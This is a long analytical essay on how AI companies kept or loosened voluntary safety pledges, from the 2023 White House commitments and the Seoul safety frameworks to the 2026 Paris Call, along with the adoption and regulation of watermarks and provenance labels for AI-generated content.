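OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, at first only for developers. Willison noted in *GPT-4.1* (2025) that it scored higher on coding tests than the earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI kept to that position in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. It also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for test results, and said it would publish its internal evaluations more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

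Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on the meaning of "current" in the July 2023 text. If the current frontier means the models available that month, GPT-4.1 needed a report, because it was well ahead of GPT-4. If the frontier moves as better models appear, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1, though better than its predecessors at coding, was not more powerful overall. The second reading is more natural for a promise meant to last for years, but it lets a company decide whether a model is important enough to report on, and users of GPT-4.1 face the same risks under either reading.

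xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, who said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. At that point nobody outside could see the results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the delay broke none of them, although the company had made similar promises at Seoul.

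None of these launches clearly breached the 2023 text. Google published its card late, but the text set no deadline. OpenAI could plausibly argue that its model fell outside the text's scope, and xAI had never signed. Even so, people who had come to expect a safety report on launch day did not get one, and the pledge gave them no way to require it.

Embarrassment may still have had some effect. Google and xAI did publish reports, and OpenAI created its hub after a month of questions about GPT-4.1. But Google had said from the start that a card would follow, so criticism cannot be the whole explanation. A report published after millions of people have begun using a model is also less useful than one published beforehand, particularly if it reveals a danger.

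The cause of the lapses is uncertain. All three came after Executive Order 14110 was revoked and during intense competition, which fits the ratchet described earlier. But the order never required public reports, and none of the companies said it was responding to a rival.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, helped create it. The index scores developers on 100 indicators, which Wang and colleagues describe as covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use in society. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell back in the third.

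| Edition | Developers | Average out of 100 | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports on the same 100 indicators, with some information not previously public |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | They revised the indicators, and compiled the information themselves for developers that sent no report |

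These figures do not form a simple trend, because part of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking developers directly instead of searching for what they had already published. This is encouraging in one respect, since it suggests that some of the earlier secrecy was due to neglect that a request from outsiders was enough to overcome.

The fall in 2025 also has several causes. The new indicators were more demanding, and the index included xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The new entrants cannot explain the whole fall, because Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but Meta faced the harder indicators too. The safest conclusion is that the gains of 2024 did not last across the industry. The index also covers more than safety reporting, so a developer could publish a thorough account of its safety tests and still lose many points for disclosing nothing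 about its training data.

In April 2026, Anthropic went further than the 2023 commitments had asked. It announced that it was limiting the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic based its decision about who could use the model on a dangerous capability it had reported, a connection that Ee and O'Brien had found missing.

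The announcement alarmed officials in Washington and helped persuade the Trump administration to support some safety measures. The administration's June 2026 order set up a framework for testing new models before release. Like the 2023 commitments, the framework relies on the companies' cooperation, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

### The case for pledges

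One argument for the 2023 commitments is speed. The companies agreed to act immediately, while binding rules had to go through agencies or Congress. A year later, people who spoke to Transformer called the pledges a good first step, both because they were fast and because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. A pledge is also easier to correct than a statute. The White House rewrote the scope of the commitments within two months, when companies further from the frontier wanted to join.

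OpenAI made a related argument when it signed the commitments. In *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, its head of global affairs, said they would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. The wording of Executive Order 14110 supports this. The commitments had asked companies to test whether a model lowers the barriers to making weapons, helps find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or can copy itself. Three months later, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run for much the same dangers. Officials could write the order quickly partly because the leading companies had already accepted its vocabulary and could hardly call its requirements unreasonable.

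A pledge risks taking the place of the law it was supposed to prepare for. Ee and O'Brien raised this in 2023, when they asked whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. A company that has promised to test its models can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, and the public may believe that someone is checking. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

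The pledges did not prevent federal regulation at first, since the executive order arrived within months, and they could not replace it once the order was revoked. The companies had said their promises would last until binding rules took over, but neither they nor the White House had planned for what would happen if those rules were withdrawn. In California, however, SB 53 later turned a version of the promise to publish a report on each significant model into a legal duty.

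## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

The White House commitments covered testing models but not what companies should do if a test revealed a serious danger. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second pledge meant to close that gap. The sixteen companies that signed it agreed to decide in advance which risks they would refuse to take, and to publish those decisions by a fixed date.

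### A date and a document

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was broader than the one at the White House because it included xAI and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

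Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it planned to keep its models below them. It would also commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments also repeated most of the 2023 promises, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights.

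A general promise to behave responsibly is hard for outsiders to check. At Britain's first AI safety summit, six months before Seoul, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and it took journalists to find this out. By contrast, anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, and critics could then judge the company against what it had written.

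The pledge still set no penalty for breaking it. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would reveal too many commercial secrets for too little public benefit. They could also change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

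### Who published and who did not

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones before the Seoul commitments. METR, a testing non-profit, compared three frameworks in August 2024 and had counted twelve by December 2025.

Four more companies had signed by then. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records additions on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The table combines the original list of signers with the newest available count, from the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

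| Status in December 2025 | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its policy in August 2025. The six companies in the bottom row were at least ten months late, and nobody could penalise them under the pledge.

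A deadline therefore worked better than the White House's undated promises, though it worked best on companies that were already under scrutiny. None of the three Chinese signers (Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published a framework, and two other prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI both release models with open weights. The pledge raised the norm among the largest American developers but did not raise the industry's minimum standard.

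### One framework, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how a framework is supposed to work. One capability it covers is helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for which it sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

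Testing has two stages. Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if effective compute, which measures training compute and also counts improvements in method, has risen at least fourfold, or if six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. Anthropic then does a comprehensive assessment, in which it has to show that the model is well short of the threshold. If it can't, even because the tests are inconclusive, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold and increases protection.

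A model at the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The product has to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic has to protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic can release the model once it has met these requirements and checked that the model doesn't need the next level up.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated these safeguards for the first time. To meet the standard, it had built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. In its announcement of a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the framework pushed it to develop the classifiers and that some other companies have since added similar filters against biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it describes a change to the product as well as to written policy.

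### What the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve frameworks. The frameworks differ more on the central Seoul promises than on almost anything else.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
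| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

At Seoul, twenty companies promised to set thresholds and to be willing to stop both development and deployment. Only six of them have frameworks that contain all three commitments: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

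Many of the thresholds are also hard to test. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. But OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on "meaningful" help to novices, Microsoft's on "meaningful uplift" and Anthropic's on whether a model can "significantly help". None of these terms specifies how many more novices would have to succeed, or at which steps. Two companies could run the same experiment on the same model, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

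xAI and Magic rely more on numerical scores in standard tests. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a high score on questions about biology doesn't establish that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own models. By early 2026 they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

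The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model does not change the baseline. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a Meta model that gave dangerous help would not meet that threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help. A careless release by another company could then loosen Meta's rule even if its wording stayed the same.

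### How companies loosened their own rules

Every framework has a process for revision, which is reasonable because nobody in 2023 knew how to test for these dangers. It is hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment, and Anthropic's log of changes to its policy contains both kinds.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval made teams put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it added new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, in the same month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the standard's security requirements. The standard already didn't require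 protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic said it made that last change because it thought a weapon was more likely to result from many users getting past the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but Anthropic was easing the standard just as it began to apply, so it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and no outside body had to approve the change.

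OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. A new clause allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

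The argument for the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once the same help is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking that explanation in ChatGPT may inconvenience biologists and stop few attackers. The argument is strongest when a rival's model has open weights, because that model will remain available whatever OpenAI does.

The drawback is that the clause puts the ratchet described earlier into written policy. It requires OpenAI to stay stricter than the careless rival, but being only slightly stricter would be enough. If several developers adopted the same clause, one bad release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards. The company that would gain from loosening also decides whether the conditions hold, although it must announce the change, which would at least let others object.

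### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's framework had contained the firmest promise to stop. Version 2.2 describes the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under the original text, this could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

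Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

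| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good |
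| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here describes a model that could achieve in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, because the second commitment applies only if every competitor has strong precautions. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but did not commit it to pausing. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),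 which took effect in July.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It also took on new duties to explain its risks more fully, whereas the old policy had called for it to stop if they were too high. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report on its models that explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating much of the danger anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Outside experts must review any report that covers highly capable models and omits important information. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026, so this part of the policy has changed what outsiders can see.

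### Whether one company can hold a floor alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the collective action problem from the two-company example. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

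Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, which had made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered, and the US government's shift towards caring more about competitiveness than safety. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards the old policy implied for future models. It pointed to the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent.

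In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some then dismissed safety promises from any AI company and asked why others should commit to something Anthropic would not. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejected the claim that the promise had always depended on rivals, arguing that the policy could have said so directly if that had been the intention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, praised Anthropic's detailed framework and its evaluations but urged it to reverse part of version 3.0.

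Anthropic is right that one company cannot raise the industry's minimum standard alone. But this was as true in 2023 as in 2026, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". The promise therefore failed the fourth test for a reversal, which is whether it lasts when a rival breaks the norm, before any rival had done so.

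A conditional promise can still be useful. If every leading developer promised to delay as long as the others did, and could see the others doing so, none would lose by being careful. Anthropic's second commitment is such a promise. But neither the Seoul text nor the frameworks provide a way to verify what rivals are doing, and companies that never signed can free everyone else from the promise by not delaying.

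It is less clear whether version 3.0 breaches the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain above the threshold. But the commitments let companies revise their approach if they give reasons, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. The commitments also let companies define thresholds by almost any relevant factor, and a company could argue that its rivals' conduct is one.

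The number and length of frameworks have continued to grow. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions. It linked the timing to approaching deadlines under new United States and European Union rules that require such documents, so the Seoul pledge only partly explains the growth. The institute still judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

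### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, that produced another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had signed the Seoul commitments, and the other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration remained open to others, and by the next day the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted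 Sakana AI without explanation.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. In all, fifteen of the twenty Seoul signers were missing from the list. The new signers included Hugging Face, which matters because it hosts other developers' open models.

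The Paris Call asks for more than the Seoul commitments did in one respect. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no particular remedy. Governments and companies agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

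Most of the other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that allows little outside testing need not allow more. The signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds nothing in countries without such standards.

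The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, but they at least required a document by a certain date, so METR could list the companies that had failed to produce one. Mistral AI was on that list in December 2025 and signed the declaration in Paris eleven months later.

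## Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content

A provenance label is a visible notice, attached metadata or a hidden watermark showing that AI made or altered a piece of content. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks and other labels for AI-generated sound and images. By Wang and colleagues' count, they kept this promise better than any of their others. China, California and the EU have since required labelling by law.

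### Three kinds of label

A visible notice is a logo, caption or icon in the image itself. Anyone can understand it without special software, but can also crop it out. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, add that ordinary viewers may not know what the mark means and that it can spoil the picture.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. It can record which program made the file and when, but ordinary metadata is easy to change. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has a standard for detecting such changes. The company whose tool made the image signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Software can then check the signature against a list of trusted signers, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. But the whole record can still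 be lost, and social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing and changes of file format as other ways to lose it.

A hidden watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as small changes to an image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see. OpenAI uses Google DeepMind's version, SynthID, because it is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot, though it carries less information. Heavy editing can weaken a hidden watermark, and the watermark is useless without a detector. Meta said that it watermarked its images, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues looked, it had not shared the software needed to find the mark, so outsiders could not check the claim.

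### How a detector finds a watermark in text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but with a watermark it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text looks the same to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have favoured.

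Google has used the watermarking method SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it as a tournament. For each token, the system draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and scores each one using a key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in rounds, advancing the higher-scoring ones, and adds the winner to the text. More rounds make the watermark stronger. To check a finished text, the detector recomputes the scores and tests whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

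A simplified example with invented numbers shows why watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose the key marks a random half of all words as favoured. People who don't have the key will use favoured words about 50 percent of the time, while the watermarked model uses them 60 percent of the time. In 100 words, human writers average 50 favoured words with a standard deviation of 5. The model's 60 is two standard deviations higher, and roughly one human text in 40 would score that high by chance. In 400 words, the human average is 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so the model's 240 is four standard deviations higher. Fewer than one human text in 20,000 would score that high.

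The signal weakens when the model has little choice of words. If the model can choose only a quarter of those 400 words, its expected score drops from 240 to 210, which about one human text in six would match. Regaining the earlier confidence would take 6,400 words.

Computer code is hard to watermark because the wrong symbol can break a program. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and found that detection in code was close to guessing. The watermark lowered one model's correctness on coding tasks by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's. On prose, it affected quality no more than changing the random seed did.

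Even with only one false alarm in 20,000, a service that checked a million human essays would wrongly flag about 50 of them. In 2024, OpenAI gave false alarms as a reason for not releasing a text watermark it had built. It was also concerned about people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help. A correct detection shows only that the model was involved. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

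### Uneven adoption

Large developers began marking images before any of these laws took effect. In 2024, OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to images from DALL-E 3 and joined the C2PA coalition's steering committee, where Adobe and Microsoft already sat. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so companies knew a legal duty was coming. They also had reason to mark images because marks help them recognise AI-generated material, which can make a model worse if it is used for training.

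Membership in a coalition is a poor guide to what a company does in practice. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, making at least two images with each, including one of "a PhD student" and a fake news-style image, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files for metadata, known watermarks and visible notices, and read the companies' documentation. Nineteen systems (38 percent) used some machine-readable mark, and only four always added a visible notice.

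| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible notice always | Visible notice optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| App or site connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| App or site that does not name its model | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The 38 percent figure is generous, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Another weakness is that 11 used metadata without a hidden watermark, so many of their marks could disappear when images are uploaded to a platform that strips metadata. However, the researchers could have missed watermarks that companies had neither documented nor supplied a detector for.

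The White House signers had scored much higher on watermarking. The two studies measured different things, but much of the gap probably comes from their samples. Wang and colleagues looked at well-known companies that had made a promise, while Rijsbosch and colleagues included apps that anyone could find by searching for an image generator. Three of those apps showed a visible label only in the free version. Selling label-free images as a paid feature puts pressure on competitors that label everything.

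Viewers also have to see the label. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. Platforms may have little commercial reason to do better. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, according to a Politico article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

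Companies were more reluctant to mark text. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI scrapped its text watermark after almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users said in a company survey that they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. A company in that position has a strong reason to wait for its rivals to go first, even if it thinks marking is right. Google marked Gemini's text despite this pressure.

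### Labelling law in China and California

China's rules came into force first, on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures require AI services to add a visible or audible notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms, where the hidden label is most likely to be lost, must check uploads for it and tell viewers when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated.

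California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, required providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to embed provenance data in images, video and audio. According to the California Legislature's summary, they also had to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made or altered a file.

The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed it until 2 August. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the act was well intentioned but presented "implementation challenges", which he asked legislators to fix before it took effect. AB 853 also extended the law to other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must let users see the provenance data attached to content. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must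 give users the option of recording provenance data when they take a picture.

The delay gave companies seven more months, but the law that followed was stricter. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately and removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers any generative AI system that the public can use in California, including small apps like those that did badly in the 2025 audit. The August version of the bill also gave providers 72 hours, down from 96, to revoke the license of a business that broke the rules, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The measures Newsom signed that day in September include a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

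California and the EU planned their rules to start together. State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote California's act, said legislators had worked closely with the EU to arrange this (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, the chairs of the European group on marking also described the two sets of rules as aligned. A company that can comply with both sets of rules using one system has less reason to oppose either.

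### Article 50 and the EU's code on marking

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labeling duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. Providers must put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or altered media that someone could mistake for the real thing. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

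These duties began on 2 August 2026, except that providers had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the grace period did not cover new systems or deployers' notices about deepfakes. 高 also reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about the national enforcement contact point they were supposed to have in place by August 2025. A company based outside the EU with a small app may therefore face little risk of enforcement for some time.

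The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the available methods for marking text and concluded that none yet met all four criteria. Interoperability is especially difficult because each company has its own key. Anthropic's detector can estimate whether Claude helped to write a passage, but it can't recognise text from another company's model.

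To help companies comply, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content on 10 June 2026. The European Commission lets companies that sign rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. Companies that choose other methods must show that they are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them case by case. The code has an advantage over the White House and Seoul pledges because a company that refuses to sign it still has the legal duty and must do more work to prove compliance.

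More than 180 organisations had signed when the duties took effect, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. About 60 percent of them signed only the section for deployers, including the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. The provider section has 103 signers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which makes popular open-weight image models, signed both sections. The image generators Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list, and neither is xAI. Their absence doesn't show that they ignore the law, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in images from all three in 2025.

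### What companies changed

In May 2026 OpenAI began using SynthID alongside C2PA metadata on its images, so that one mark might survive if the other was lost, and opened a public tool for checking both. On 31 July, two days before the EU duties began, it extended SynthID to audio. On 5 October it announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

OpenAI's announcement about marking text is strong evidence that the law changed practice. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to use it, so the delay was not due to a lack of technology. The law also applied to its rivals, which reduced the risk of losing customers to them. The announcement covered only the EU, and it gave no sign that OpenAI wanted to mark text where the law did not require it.

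Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. The EU rule therefore changed what users received in countries with no such law, at least for now. Claude models released on or after 2 August mark their text from launch, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company is working on adding marks to older models.

Some of those users were angry. Nemecek and colleagues describe complaints that the watermark would ruin code, identify users or be impossible to escape, as well as press reports of cancelled subscriptions. More than 10,000 people endorsed a GitHub tool that supposedly removed the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic noted, among other things, that other major developers had signed the same code and would add their own watermarks, which was probably more relevant to customers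 thinking of leaving than the mathematics.

The complaint about quality has little support. Google compared marked and unmarked responses across nearly 20 million Gemini conversations and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. But Google ran its test itself, and Anthropic has not released matching samples of marked and unmarked text that would let outsiders repeat the comparison on Claude.

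Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user. But a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matched, without adding anything to the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outside tests can't detect whether a company does this. They recommend independent audits of how companies manage their keys and a shared protocol for testing detectors. Outsiders have confirmed one of Anthropic's assurances, that the text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens.

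### Why labels were easier to restore than tests

Skipping safety testing can let a company launch weeks earlier, but leaving out a watermark saves it very little. Anthropic says its text watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the price. In the earlier two-company example, a company gained 2 by skipping tests. If it gains only 0.1 by leaving out an image label, the same fine of 15 can deter it even when the chance of having to pay is less than 1 percent.

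The chance of getting caught is also higher. Three researchers could test 50 image generators by downloading pictures and running free software on them, but finding out how thoroughly a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities usually requires the developer's cooperation. Both conditions are less favourable for text, because marking may drive customers away and outsiders need the company's detector to check for the mark.

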